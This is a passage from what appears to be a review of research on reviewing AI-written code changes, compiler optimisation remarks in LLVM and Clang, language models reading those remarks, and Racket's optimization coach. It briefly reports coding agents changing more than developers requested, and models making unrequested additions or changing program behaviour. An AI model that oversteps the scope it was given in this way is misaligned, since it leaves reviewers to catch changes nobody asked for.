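| Extra time spent understanding a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| A description without the needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
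| Missing author reasoning that they needed to review effectively | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| An author who couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Far more reviewers said descriptions had improved than said they had got worse. Yet more reviewers also encountered authors who couldn't justify a change, and more spent extra time on poorly explained changes. This is probably because AI tools describe more fully what a change does but don't record why anyone chose it. The study didn't test this explanation, and about as many respondents encountered missing reasoning less often as more often, which complicates it.

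The interviews also make the situation sound worse than the survey does. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and that mistakes kept coming back, while survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy loads, and that most were recruited from two code repositories, one of which contained a lot of old code, which AI tools handle less well. The survey is the better guide to the typical reviewer, although people with strong views may have been more likely to answer it.

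### Reviewability debt

A code change can be correct and still be hard to approve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but its intent, scope, testing or ownership is unresolved. With the upload code, a reviewer would have to find out whether anyone wanted failed files discarded, whether a test covers that case, and who is responsible if a customer loses a document.

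The name comes from technical debt, but this debt affects reviewers immediately, through defensive checking, repeated questions and delays. Code authors may also learn less, because reviewers put less effort into explaining things to someone who seems to be forwarding an AI tool's output. The concept is Rahman, Alam and colleagues' interpretation of survey answers. They did not measure the debt, for example in hours or defects.

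Most respondents (78%) had reviewed at least ten pull requests containing AI-written code. Before starting a detailed review of one, 67% said they require passing tests and 57% a clear description or statement of intent. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code mattered to 42%. Only 19% said they apply the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the code.

The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. About half chose very large changes that the author hadn't divided up, and a similar share chose behaviour changes without tests. Unfamiliar code that came without context or reasons was chosen by 46%. Respondents picked these answers from lists, so the percentages measure agreement with the researchers' options rather than what reviewers would have raised unprompted. However, respondents also raised questions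 about tests, intent and ownership in written answers before they saw the lists.

Respondents also rated how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming that automated tests passed. The largest gap was for refactoring, which reorganises code and is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged: 52% were likely to accept a human's work, but only 20% an AI tool's. Many reviewers seem to trust a colleague more than an AI tool to leave the behaviour unchanged. Few were likely to accept unexplained changes to security-sensitive code from either a human (8%) or an AI tool (5%).

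These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about human-written changes always came first and the AI question put more emphasis on explanation. Practice may also differ from stated intentions. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the author's seniority biased code review but disclosing AI use did not.

Better writing can't remove reviewability debt completely. A careful description used to suggest that its author understood the change, since writing one took some understanding. Authors can now get fluent descriptions from AI tools with little effort, so reviewers look for other signs of understanding, such as how the author responds to questions. An assistant's report can state the intent and list the tests, but a well-written report doesn't show that any person has understood the code. It could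 even hide the problem by making a neglected change look well prepared.

### What review records show

Developers can be wrong about their own work with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an earlier study in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Records of actual reviews are therefore a valuable check on the surveys.

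*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of changed code, drawn from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. A person began the review of human-written code in 116,874 of these conversations, and of agent-written code in only 6,519 (2.3% of the total). An AI model sorted the opening comments by type, and its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 383.

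When people reviewed agent-written code, their conversations were 11.8% longer than the 1.76-comment average for human-written code, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra discussion had little to do with design. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

Reviewers opened 31% of conversations about human-written code with a question about its context, reasons or intent, but only 17% of those about agent-written code. Comments that only proposed a change, without asking anything or identifying a weakness, accounted for 11.7% with human-written code and 32.6% with agent-written code. The lower share of questions is surprising, because reviewers say in the surveys that they struggle to work out what AI-written code is for.

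There are several possible explanations. Reviewers may have given the agent its task and already know its purpose. They may think an agent's answer to "why" isn't worth having, and tell it what to do instead. Or they may look for reasons elsewhere. Of the survey respondents whom Newman and colleagues asked about their own use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand pull requests. However, a tool given only the finished code can produce a plausible reason that may not be the real one.

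The records also miss the situation that reviewers complain about most. Zhong and colleagues counted code as agent-written only if an agent's account had opened the pull request, so they counted agent-written code that developers submitted under their own names as human-written. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about developers who can't explain the code they submit. It also leaves out every approval without a comment, and reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues handled most of their extra work with such approvals.

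A related code change followed 47.6% of human reviews of human-written code, but only 17.5% of human reviews of agent-written code. This gap doesn't show that agents ignore most of what reviewers tell them, because the figures count only changes made before an AI agent joined the conversation. About two thirds of conversations about agent-written code continued with a reply from the agent. Of the third that ended before then, roughly half were followed by a change, which is close to the figure for human-written code. Changes did become less common as discussions with agents went on.

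Automated reviewers ask for reasons even less often than people do, since over 95% of their comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects.

### What reviewers ask for

Newman and colleagues gave respondents a list of 14 strategies for dealing with the burden of review, other than using AI, and asked which two had helped most. The most common answers were expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%) and giving reviewers more context on the author's intent or decisions (26%). Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code came third (19%).

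Fewer respondents had used the second strategy or seen others use it (36%, compared with 41% for self-review). That means roughly 70% of those who knew the practice put it among their top two, slightly more than for self-review. The comparison is rough, because people who knew only a couple of strategies had little to choose from. These are also opinions about what helps, and nobody has measured whether giving reviewers this context improves decisions.

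Reviewers seem less interested in how the code was written. Only 10% ranked information about how AI was used and how well the author understood the result among their top two. One interviewee said that knowing AI wrote everything makes her ask whether the change is right at all. Another didn't find such disclosures useful. A general label that AI helped contains no information about any particular choice.

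Some of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues wanted evidence suited to the kind of change. For a database change, this might be the database's plan for running the query, plus a way to undo the change. For a change meant to help blind users, it might be a screen reader test. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for new team rules were of this type. The researchers also propose a "stewardship trace", a visible record of what AI generated, what a person revised, what testing was done, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code.

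Taken together, the studies point to the following information that reviewers want and often have to do without:

- **Why the change takes this approach.** A third of the reviewers in *Level Up!* spend extra time on poorly explained changes at least half the time. The reasons may exist only in a plan that the developer and agent made together.
- **Which parts nobody asked for.** One interviewee often has to ask whether an addition was intentional, and the answer is often no. Among developers who run agents, 51% have stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested.
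- **Evidence that fits the risk.** In *Level Up!*, 40% said that pull requests lack evidence of adequate testing at least half the time.
- **Assumptions that nobody has checked.** No survey counted how often pull requests include these, so their absence is the least well documented.
- **What the agent did outside the diff.** When developers described what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 35% of the answers asked to see what agents do and why. Few developers now keep or check such a record.
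- **What changed since the last round of review.** Without this, a small correction can force the reviewer to read the whole change again.
- **What a person has checked, and who will maintain the code.** An assistant can leave a place for this in its report, but a person has to fill it in.

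## How optimising compilers report what they did and did not do

Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler, has been able to report its optimisation decisions since 2014. Its developers soon found that a complete report was too long to read and contained much that readers could not act on, a problem AI coding assistants now share.

### What the compiler decides

The two optimisations that come up most often in these reports are inlining and vectorisation. Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code, which avoids the overhead of the call and often makes further optimisations possible. Vectorisation uses processor instructions that apply the same operation to several numbers at once, so one pass through a loop can replace several.

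Deo (2026), in *How the Temperature Sweep Can Help Design Compiler Diagnostics*, a master's thesis, gives examples of loops that Clang can and can't vectorise. This one is easy:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < N; i++)
    a[i] = a[i] * b[i] * c[i];
```

Each iteration uses its own elements of the three lists, so the order doesn't matter, and Clang handles eight elements at a time. A slightly different loop defeats it:

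```c
for (int i = 0; i < N - 1; i++) {
    a[i] = a[i] * c[i];
    b[i] = b[i] + a[i + 1] * d[i];
}
```

Each iteration in this loop reads an element of `a` that the next iteration will overwrite. Suppose `a` starts as 1, 2, 3 and every element of `c` is 10. In the original order, the first iteration reads the second element while it is still 2. If the processor ran the first line for eight elements together, that element would already be 20 when the second line read it, and the result would be wrong. Clang therefore does not vectorise the loop. If a programmer adds one line that copies `a[i + 1]` into a temporary variable at the start of each iteration, Clang vectorises it.

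By default, the programmer never finds out that this line would have helped. The slow version gives correct results, so the compiler issues no error or warning.

### LLVM's remarks

Clang is built on LLVM, a set of compiler components that other languages such as Swift also use. LLVM works in passes, each of which performs one kind of analysis or rewriting. An optimisation remark is a message from a pass that it applied an optimisation, or failed to, at a given place in the code. The release notes in a May 2014 patch by dnovillo (2014), in *Add documentation for -Rpass*, introduced three options for requesting remarks, which correspond to the three main types in LLVM's *Remarks*, the official documentation:

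- A passed remark reports an optimisation that the compiler applied, for example that it inlined one function into another because the programmer had marked it for inlining.
- A missed remark reports an optimisation that the compiler attempted but couldn't perform.
- An analysis remark gives background information, such as the number of instructions in a function.

Remark types don't always match what a reader would expect. *Using and Improving Optimization Remarks* (Stadler, 2025) gives an example where the reason Clang didn't vectorise a loop appears in an analysis remark, so a programmer who asked only for missed remarks wouldn't see it.

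Remarks can appear on screen during compilation, or LLVM can save them to a file as structured records. The record for the second loop above contains the following:

| Field | Value for the second loop | Always present? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Analysis | Yes |
| Pass | loop-vectorize | Yes |
| Name of the remark | UnsafeDep | Yes |
| Function | s212 | Yes |
| Location | File tsvc.c, line 838, column 21 | No |
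| Hotness (how often the code runs) | None | No |
| Arguments | An explanation, a suggestion, and the location of the conflicting access on line 837 | No |

A remark's mandatory fields identify the decision, but the location and the explanation are optional. An argument can also have its own location, so one remark can connect two places in the code. Reviewers of an assistant's work also need such connections when a problem spans several files.

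The simplest way to shorten the output is to filter it by pass. With `-Rpass-missed=inline`, the compiler reports only failed attempts at inlining. This works well for someone who already suspects that inlining is the problem and knows what the pass is called, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know where to start.

### Filtering by hotness

In *Filter optimization remarks by the hotness of the code region*, a post to LLVM's mailing list, Nemet (2016) complained that large programs produced a lot of output to sift through. Nemet suggested showing only remarks about hot code, meaning code that runs often. This relies on profile-guided optimisation, in which developers first run the program on typical work, count how often each part executes, and give the counts to the compiler. Nemet mainly wanted to see why the compiler missed optimisations in hot code, where fixing them was most likely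 to help.

Nemet first planned to have the compiler discard remarks about everything except the hottest regions. Hal Finkel of Argonne National Laboratory thought it should instead attach the hotness to each remark and leave the filtering to other tools, because users might want different thresholds and a tool might need one threshold for inlining and another for vectorisation. Nemet agreed, and they settled on having the compiler save the remarks with their hotness and a separate program turn them into a report. Nemet also warned that large programs might produce too many remarks to save, in which case the compiler would still have to filter some out.

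By September 2016, LLVM's *Add -fdiagnostics-show-hotness* (2016) had given Clang an option to display hotness and a warning that the option needs profile data. In the talk *Compiler-assisted Performance Analysis*, Nemet (2016) listed three problems with the raw output: remarks about hot and cold code were mixed together, the remarks were in no particular order, and successes were mixed with failures. He also presented opt-viewer, a tool that displays remarks beside the source code on a web page.

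The warning about size proved right the following year. Gesiak (2017), in *Next steps for optimization remarks?*, reported that opt-viewer had produced no result after more than an hour on over 6,000 files of remarks from one large program. Simon Whittaker replied that the code of a recent PlayStation 4 game produced more than 10 GiB of remarks. Nemet proposed a threshold below which LLVM wouldn't produce a remark, and Finkel accepted it because users could set it without learning how the compiler works. *Add -fdiagnostics-hotness-threshold* (modocache, 2017) soon added the threshold to Clang.

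The case for hotness filtering is based on developers' experience and the size of the files. Nobody in these discussions measured whether programmers who got filtered remarks fixed more problems. Hotness is also only a rough guide to importance, because it measures how often code runs, not how much time an optimisation would save.

Hotness, or how often code runs, would be a poor guide to which of an assistant's decisions to show. Code that discards an upload after three failures rarely runs, so a hotness filter would hide the decision a reviewer most needs to see. Finkel's separation of recording from filtering transfers better, because an assistant could record its decisions once and each reader could then choose how many to see. But the remarks for one game took up 10 GiB, so recording every decision probably isn't practical.

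### Noise and remarks that nobody can act on

Hotness filtering still leaves remarks about hot code that the programmer can't change. When Gesiak asked which passes should produce remarks, Nemet answered that LLVM should report most successful optimisations, but missed ones only where the user has a good chance of acting on them. The last time he had checked, the most common missed-optimisation remark was that the compiler couldn't inline a function because its definition was missing. He thought LLVM should drop this remark for functions in system headers, which programmers don't normally edit. Finkel added that remarks too noisy for a person might suit a tool that combines many of them into a shorter report.

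Another developer in the thread, Davide Italiano, pointed out that the number of remarks rises sharply when LLVM optimises a whole program at once, because each function it inlines creates new opportunities elsewhere. Heavy optimisation can also corrupt the link between the machine code and the source, so some remarks have an unreliable location.

Nemet designed opt-viewer for compiler developers first. *OptView2*, a later version for people who write ordinary programs, cuts the output much further. It ignores system headers, keeps only remarks about failed optimisations, lists each type of remark once per location in its index, and shows at most five repeated remarks on any line. Shilon's talk about the tool, *optview2* (2021), also explains typical remarks in plain language, for example that the compiler couldn't inline a function because it had only the declaration.

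A compiler's report can reasonably leave out successful optimisations, because a programmer rarely objects to faster code that gives the same results. Leaving out successes would be a mistake in a report on an assistant's decisions, because the reviewer might object to something the assistant did exactly as planned, such as discarding failed uploads.

These problems remain partly unsolved. In October 2025, Stadler, who had worked with engineers at Apple, still questioned how easily people can find remarks and act on them. In his example, a loop adds up numbers using two small functions. In one remark, the compiler reports that it can't prove reordering the additions is safe and gives a setting that allows it. In another, it reports only that a "call instruction cannot be vectorized", which leaves the programmer to work out what to change. The first remark also points to the addition inside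 one of the functions, so someone looking at the loop could miss the remark.

Stadler distinguishes between compiler users, who want to understand and influence what the compiler does to their program, and compiler developers, who want data about the compiler itself. He also proposed labelling remarks with tags, including "Actionable". Newer LLVM tools can remove duplicates, filter remarks in bulk and summarise how often the compiler inlined each function. Optimization coaching, an older line of research, goes further by ranking missed optimisations and adding advice.

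### CompilerGPT: a language model reads the report

*CompilerGPT* (Pirkelbauer and Liao, 2025) describes optimisation reports as cryptic and verbose. The reports use terms that only compiler experts know, and give the line where a problem occurred without explaining how to change the code. They contain so many messages, often about the same underlying problem, that it is hard to tell which matter most. Each compiler also has its own style of report. These criticisms are the judgement of two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who illustrated them with a report on a matrix multiplication but did not survey programmers.

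CompilerGPT compiles a program and sends a language model the code, the running time and the compiler's optimisation report. It prompts the model to identify the three issues most likely to affect performance, then to rewrite the code to address the most important one. CompilerGPT compiles and tests the new version, sends any error messages back to the model, and repeats the process for six iterations.

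Pirkelbauer and Liao tried this on five programs with two compilers (Clang and GCC) and two models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7), running each combination five times. The best speedup in each case, where 1.0 means no improvement, was:

| Program | GPT-4o, Clang | Sonnet, Clang | GPT-4o, GCC | Sonnet, GCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Prefix sum (running totals) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
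| Smith-Waterman (sequence matching) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NAS BT (scientific benchmark) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| NAS FT (scientific benchmark) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 6.5-fold speedup is an outlier, and the combination that produced it averaged only 2.73-fold. The models achieved very little on the two scientific benchmarks, which are longer and harder to optimise.

Pirkelbauer and Liao didn't run the system without the reports, so it is unclear how much the reports contributed. They reasoned that a model without a report might redesign the algorithm, which they wanted to prevent. Even with a report, the models sometimes went beyond it. For Smith-Waterman, Sonnet identified a section of code where parallel threads might be waiting for each other, which the report never explicitly mentioned. A programmer might welcome that insight, but a model asked to summarise a log of decisions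 may also add things that aren't in the log.

The models also made mistakes that would be easy to miss in a diff. In the best run on matrix multiplication, Sonnet twice switched to a less precise number type, and a test written to catch that error caught it both times.

*AutoPass* (2026) describes another system that uses a model to read Clang's remarks. One agent summarises the remarks by sorting them into categories and adding clues about what the code is for, and a second agent uses the summary to plan the optimisation.

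### Precise remarks and vague ones

Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, tested a model with and without the compiler's remarks, a comparison that CompilerGPT lacks. They used TSVC, a set of 151 loops for testing how well compilers vectorise, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to rewrite each loop so that the compiler would vectorise it. They excluded loops that the compiler could already vectorise and ran 100 trials per remaining loop in each configuration. An attempt succeeded if the compiler then vectorised the loop and tests found no change in its results.

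With Clang, remarks raised the success rate from 0.80% to 2.68%. With Intel's compiler, which has a reputation for more detailed reports, it rose from 2.38% to 6.95%. These are roughly threefold improvements, but the model still failed more than 90% of the time. (The abstract attributes the 3.3-fold increase to precise remarks, but it is the effect of all Clang's existing remarks together.)

Individual remarks differed widely in their effects, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how much selected remarks changed the success rate, in percentage points, at three temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

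| Remark | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang: unsafe dependency | −0.08 | +4.5 | +6.25 |
| Clang: can't identify array bounds | +7 | −2 | −3 |
| Clang: problem with a library call or instruction | 0 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Intel: output dependence | +11 | +26 | +10 |
| Hand-written: write-after-read | +45 | +40.8 | +35.2 |
| Hand-written: read-after-write | 0 | +50 | +59 |
| Hand-written: write-after-write | 0 | +9 | +7 |

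The researchers wrote the last three remarks themselves to replace Clang's vague message about "unsafe dependent memory operations". Their remarks gave the two conflicting accesses, the line and column of each, and the kind of conflict. In a write-after-read conflict, for example, one iteration must read a value before a later iteration overwrites it, as in the second loop above.

Precision may not explain all of these large gains. The write-after-read remark also included a hint to store the value in a temporary variable, which is practically the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the hint's effect from that of the better explanation. The gains for read-after-write are whole numbers, as one would expect if they came from 100 trials on a single loop, so the estimate may depend on very few cases.

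The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Deo and colleagues single out a Clang remark about a value that the compiler couldn't identify as a "reduction" (a running total or similar). On some loops, the remark led the model to change what the program computed to meet a requirement it had misinterpreted. But averaged over all the loops that produced this remark, success rose by about one point at the two higher temperatures. Vague remarks can do harm, but these results don't show that they usually do.

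### Description and advice

Deo's thesis repeats the comparison with Qwen3-Coder, a newer model with 30 billion parameters. Clang's remarks raised the model's success rate from 5.48% to 15.15% on the 62 loops that Clang couldn't vectorise. A t-test on the average gain gives p = 0.0032, but a small number of loops account for the improvement. Remarks helped on 10 loops, hurt on four and made no difference on 48. A sign test, which counts only how many loops improved or got worse, isn't significant (p = 0.18), which Deo attributes to the many loops that didn't change.

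The thesis separates two qualities of a compiler message. Descriptiveness is how well it explains the problem, and prescriptiveness is how directly it leads to a solution. To measure them, Deo uses temperature, which works as follows. A model gives each possible next piece of text a score $z_i$ and chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If two options have scores of 2 and 1, the model is about 148 times as likely to pick the first at a temperature of 0.2, but only 2.3 times as likely at 1.2. Deo reasons that a model at low temperature will follow explicit advice, whereas it needs the variety of a higher temperature to work out a solution from a description. The prescriptiveness score is therefore the gain in success rate at the lowest temperature:

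$$P = s_{\text{with}}(0.2) - s_{\text{without}}(0.2)$$

where $s$ is the success rate with or without the message. A message counts as descriptive if it helps most at a higher temperature.

Clang's remark about unsafe dependencies scored −0.013. A loss of 1.3 percentage points could easily be chance, but Deo also found that the remark recommends a compiler directive for splitting the loop in two that didn't work on any loop in TSVC. Deo replaced the directive with general advice to try splitting the loop and added the type of conflict, and the score rose to 0.141. Here too, the explanation and the advice changed together, and Deo tested the new remark on the same loops that had exposed the fault.

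A compiler remark can give useful advice without stating a fix. In one remark, Clang explains that it can't vectorise a loop that both writes to memory and might exit early. The remark suggests no code change, yet it scored 0.05, because the explanation makes the solution fairly obvious: checking for the exit in one loop and writing to memory in another.

The measure of descriptiveness is less reliable. A message can appear to help more at high temperature only because the model does worse without it at that temperature, and Deo found that this had happened with one remark.

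In all these experiments, the reader was a language model, not a person. Deo notes that models can process large amounts of text quickly but make surprisingly basic mistakes, so the qualities that make a message readable for people may not matter for models. If a model does better with a longer remark, that isn't evidence that a busy reviewer would too. Deo's test can't be repeated on people because it relies on the model's temperature setting.

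The model's task also differed from a reviewer's, because the model had to make a change that the compiler could check, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether a change is acceptable. Clang's remark about reordering additions is an example. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so a different order can give a slightly different total. The remark recommends a directive that permits the reordering, and Deo inspected the trials and found that the model had inserted it 100 times out of 100. That counts as a success in the experiment, but someone responsible for a bank's accounts would first want to know whether the totals might change.

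## How optimization coaching turns a compiler's log into a short ranked report

LLVM's tools can filter remarks by how often the code runs, but programmers still have to work out which remarks share a cause and what to change. An optimization coach does part of that work by turning a compiler's log of decisions into a short ranked report with advice. St-Amour, Tobin-Hochstadt and Felleisen introduced the idea in *Optimization Coaching* (2012) and built a coach for Racket, a programming language in the Lisp family.

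The researchers who developed optimization coaching wanted to spare programmers from reading machine code to find out what the compiler had done, which is difficult even for experts. During a discussion of a slow ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating rays of light), the developers of Racket's compiler disagreed publicly about whether it had inlined a function. They had to disassemble the program to find out.

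The coach reports successes, meaning optimisations that the compiler applied, and near misses. A near miss is an optimisation that the compiler could have performed had it known a little more. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Log.** The compiler records the optimisations that it applied and those that it attempted but couldn't apply.
2. **Prune.** The coach discards failures that the programmer can't fix or probably wouldn't want to.
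3. **Merge.** It combines failures that have the same cause or affect the same piece of code.
4. **Rank.** It gives each remaining near miss a score, called its badness.
5. **Recommend.** Where possible, it adds a change to the source code that would let the optimisation go ahead.
6. **Show on demand.** It colours the affected code and displays the details only when the programmer clicks.

Unlike CompilerGPT, the coach uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so every item in its report comes from entries in the log.

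### What goes into the log

The coach covers two kinds of optimisation, inlining and specialisation. Specialisation happens in Typed Racket, a version of the language in which programmers declare what type of value each variable holds. Racket's ordinary addition and multiplication accept integers, fractions and floats (numbers stored with a decimal point), so the program has to check which type it received each time. If the declared types guarantee that every argument is a float, the compiler can substitute a faster operation that works only on floats. For example, it does this when a function multiplies a price, declared as a float, by 1.0625 to add sales tax. The log entry gives the location, the expression, the argument types and the name of the optimisation.

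St-Amour and colleagues aim to log every decision the compiler makes, but they had to choose what counts as a decision. Logging every expression the compiler left alone would produce a huge amount of useless data, so they log a failed specialisation only where specialisation was conceivable, such as an addition that stayed generic, and leave out ordinary function calls.

The inlining log records only the cases that the compiler evaluated and rejected, along with the reason. The usual reason is a lack of "fuel", a limited allowance at each call site that stops the program from growing too large. Inlining a function uses fuel in proportion to the function's size. In one log entry, the function had a size of 77 and only 8 units of fuel remained.

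The inliner's decisions depend on so many factors that logging them all was unrealistic. The researchers also didn't want the logging code to complicate the inliner, so they added messages only to existing code paths.

### Pruning

Most logged failures are of no interest to the programmer. To find the ones that might be, the coach measures optimisation proximity, or how close an optimisation came to happening. Each kind of optimisation needs its own measure. For specialisation, it is the number of arguments whose types would have to change. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the types of the arguments and $S$ is the set of types that have a fast version of the operation, the definition amounts to

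$$d = \min_{\tau \in S} \left|\{\, i : t_i \text{ cannot be converted to } \tau \,\}\right|$$

The coach keeps a failure if $d$ is at most 1. In Typed Racket, a value of type Float is always a float, while a value of type Real might be a float, an integer or a fraction. Addition has a fast version for Float but none for Real, which gives the following results:

| Types of the arguments | Changes needed | What happens |
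|---|---|---|
| Float, Float | 0 | The compiler specialises the addition |
| Float, Real | 1 ("1-close") | The coach keeps the failure |
| Float, Real, Real | 2 ("2-close") | The coach drops the failure |

The coach uses proximity to guess what the programmer wanted. Someone who adds a Float to a Real may well have meant to use floats throughout and overlooked one variable. But a function that sums a list of any kind of number is meant to be generic, and advice to restrict it to floats would be a nuisance. Its addition is 2-close, so the coach ignores it. The guess can be wrong, for instance when a programmer declared two variables too loosely and would gladly have changed both. The researchers say that a threshold of 1 works well in practice, but they report no comparison with other thresholds.

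The coach also prunes failures for three other reasons:

- **The code isn't in the source.** Macros (rules that generate code) and earlier optimisations can add code that the programmer never wrote and can't edit directly.
- **The slow behaviour is probably intended.** The function that adds up any kind of number is an example, and proximity is one way to detect such cases.
- **The failure is harmless.** A compiler may copy the body of a loop several times so that the program jumps back to the start less often, which is called unrolling. It has to stop at some point, and the log records the decision to stop as a failure.

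Harmless failures are a particular problem in Racket. Its loops are functions that call themselves, so the same part of the compiler handles both loop unrolling and ordinary inlining, and the log doesn't separate them. If the coach treated them alike, it would raise a false alarm whenever unrolling stopped. It could also report success for a function that the compiler had unrolled several times but never inlined where the rest of the program called it. The coach uses a rule of thumb based on recursion to tell the two apart.

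### Merging failures that share a cause

One failed optimisation can cause another. St-Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the last line of a random-number generator:

```racket
(/ (* max last) IM)
```

Racket puts the operator first, so this multiplies `max` by `last` and divides the result by `IM`. `max` is the float 156.8, while `last` and `IM` are integers. Most programmers would expect fast float arithmetic here, because multiplying a float by an integer in Racket normally gives a float. The exception is that multiplying a float by the integer 0 gives the integer 0. The compiler therefore can't guarantee that the product is a float, and it leaves the multiplication generic. The division then receives a value that might not be a float, so it stays generic too. The log contains both failures:

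| Expression | Types of the arguments | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| `(* max last)` | Float, Integer | Generic multiplication |
| `(/ (* max last) IM)` | Real, Integer | Generic division |

The coach connects these entries through their irritants, which are the terms inside an expression that blocked its optimisation. The division has two irritants, the product and `IM`. The product is itself a failed optimisation with its own irritant, `last`. Together they form a tree:

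```text
division
├── multiplication
│   └── last
└── IM
```

The coach merges the whole tree into one entry. The division at the root becomes the entry's subject, and the leaves, `last` and `IM`, become its irritants. The coach leaves out the multiplication because it only passed on a problem that began with `last`. The researchers call this causality merging. The programmer then has one item to read, which identifies the two variables to change. Once the programmer converts both to floats, the coach confirms that the compiler can optimise further.

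Neither argument of the division in the example is a Float, so on a strict count the division is 2-close and the coach should have pruned it before merging. The researchers don't explain why it wasn't pruned, though the coach may treat an integer as convertible to a float.

The size of the tree determines the merged entry's badness. The example contains two failures, so it ranks above a near miss that contains only one. Larger trees rank higher because fixing the cause of a long chain of failures enables many optimisations together. But badness depends on the number of failures rather than on running time, so two failures in code that runs once rank above a single failure in a loop that runs a million times.

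### Merging failures in the same place

The coach merges entries about inlining differently. The log has an entry for every place where the compiler tried to inline a function, so a widely used function can produce dozens. Programmers can do little about individual entries, because they mostly influence inlining by changing the function's definition. The coach therefore combines all the entries for a function and compares the successes with the failures, a step called locality merging.

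In the 2012 version, the coach used the ratio of successes to failures, with thresholds that the researchers found by trial. A later account, St-Amour (2015), in *How to Generate Actionable Advice about Performance Problems*, a doctoral dissertation, gives a formula:

$$\text{badness} = \text{outright failures} + \text{out-of-fuel failures} - \text{successes}$$

An outright failure is one that more fuel wouldn't have prevented. Suppose a program calls a small function from ten places, and the compiler inlines it in three and runs out of fuel in seven. The badness is 7 − 3 = 4, and the programmer sees one near miss instead of ten log entries. If the compiler had inlined it in seven places and failed in three, the badness would be −4, and the coach would report a success.

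An earlier formula, which counted only failures, produced one recommendation for a small test program, binarytrees. Following it slowed the program to 0.98 times its original speed. When St-Amour changed the formula to subtract successes, the recommendation disappeared. This is only one case, but it suggests that a log needs to include successes to produce good advice, even if the report is mainly about failures.

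The coach also groups unrelated reports about the same piece of code so that the programmer can find them in one place, but it doesn't draw a conclusion from them.

### Advice and display

The coach's recommendations address the irritants. In the random-number example, it recommends changing `last` and `IM` to floats. Its advice on inlining is less precise, and may be to make the function smaller, sometimes with an estimate of how much, or to turn it into a macro, which copies the code into every place that uses it. The coach doesn't recommend a macro for a function that calls itself, because the copying would never end. If it has no recommendation, it still shows the irritants, since knowing the cause may help.

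The coach can recommend changes that the compiler couldn't make, because its recommendations don't have to preserve the program's behaviour exactly. In one of the researchers' examples, a function adds 20 to a position in a network packet, to skip the header, and reads the byte there. The position's type allows only small integers, which are fast to add, but the sum might exceed the limit, so the compiler has to use the slower, general addition. The coach recommends a narrower type for the position, so that the sum always stays within range. The compiler can't make that change, because it would rule out positions that the original program accepted. The programmer may know that no real packet is long enough to need those positions, and can reject the advice if it is wrong.

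The coach displays its results in DrRacket, an editor for Racket programs. When the programmer presses a button, it highlights successes in green and near misses in red, with darker reds for higher badness. Code with both is red, because the researchers consider missed optimisations more important to show. Clicking on a highlight opens an explanation with the relevant code, the irritants and any recommendation.

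Showing successful optimisations can save programmers unnecessary work. An expert had tuned one test program by hand, and some of the changes duplicated optimisations the compiler was already making. The green highlights would have shown this.

### How well the Racket coach worked

St-Amour and colleagues first tested the coach on five small benchmark programs that expert Racket programmers had already tuned by hand. They applied all of the coach's recommendations to the untuned version of each program, then compared the running time of the result with those of the untuned and expert versions. Three of the five programs became significantly faster, and two of those almost matched the expert version.

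They report no false positives, because the experts had made every optimisation that the coach recommended. The experts had also made improvements outside the coach's scope, such as replacing one data structure with a more efficient one. Agreement with experts is a sensible test, but the programs were very short (the longest had 166 lines), which left little room for irrelevant advice.

The researchers then tried two real applications, one of which was an 860-line video chat client. The coach showed that the compiler had inlined most of the small functions that decode the video, but flagged the three largest. It ranked two of these above the third by highlighting them in a darker red. Turning those two into macros took a one-line change each, required no understanding of what the functions did, and made decoding faster. Following the third recommendation made a negligible difference.

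This result supports the ranking for one program, but it also shows a weakness. Badness only measures how a near miss compares with others in the same program. Once the two important problems were gone, the display didn't show that the third hardly mattered. A programmer with well-tuned code could therefore receive a ranked report with no items worth fixing.

The other application was the 3,199-line ray tracer that the compiler's developers had argued about. The coach identified three functions that the compiler had failed to inline. The ray tracer's author had already found the same three after considerable effort, and fixing them accounted for most of his speedup.

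In all these tests, the researchers applied the coach's advice themselves, and they did not run a user study. They had designed the coach and knew the compiler well, so they may have found the advice easier to interpret than other programmers would. The 2012 coach also had no information about which code ran often, so it could recommend changes to code that hardly affected the running time.

### A second test, with profiles

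For the dissertation, St-Amour added profiling, which measures how much time a program spends in each function. The coach starts with the function that takes the most time and adds others until the group accounts for 90% of the running time. It then drops every near miss outside this group. Fixing those near misses could save at most 10% of the running time.

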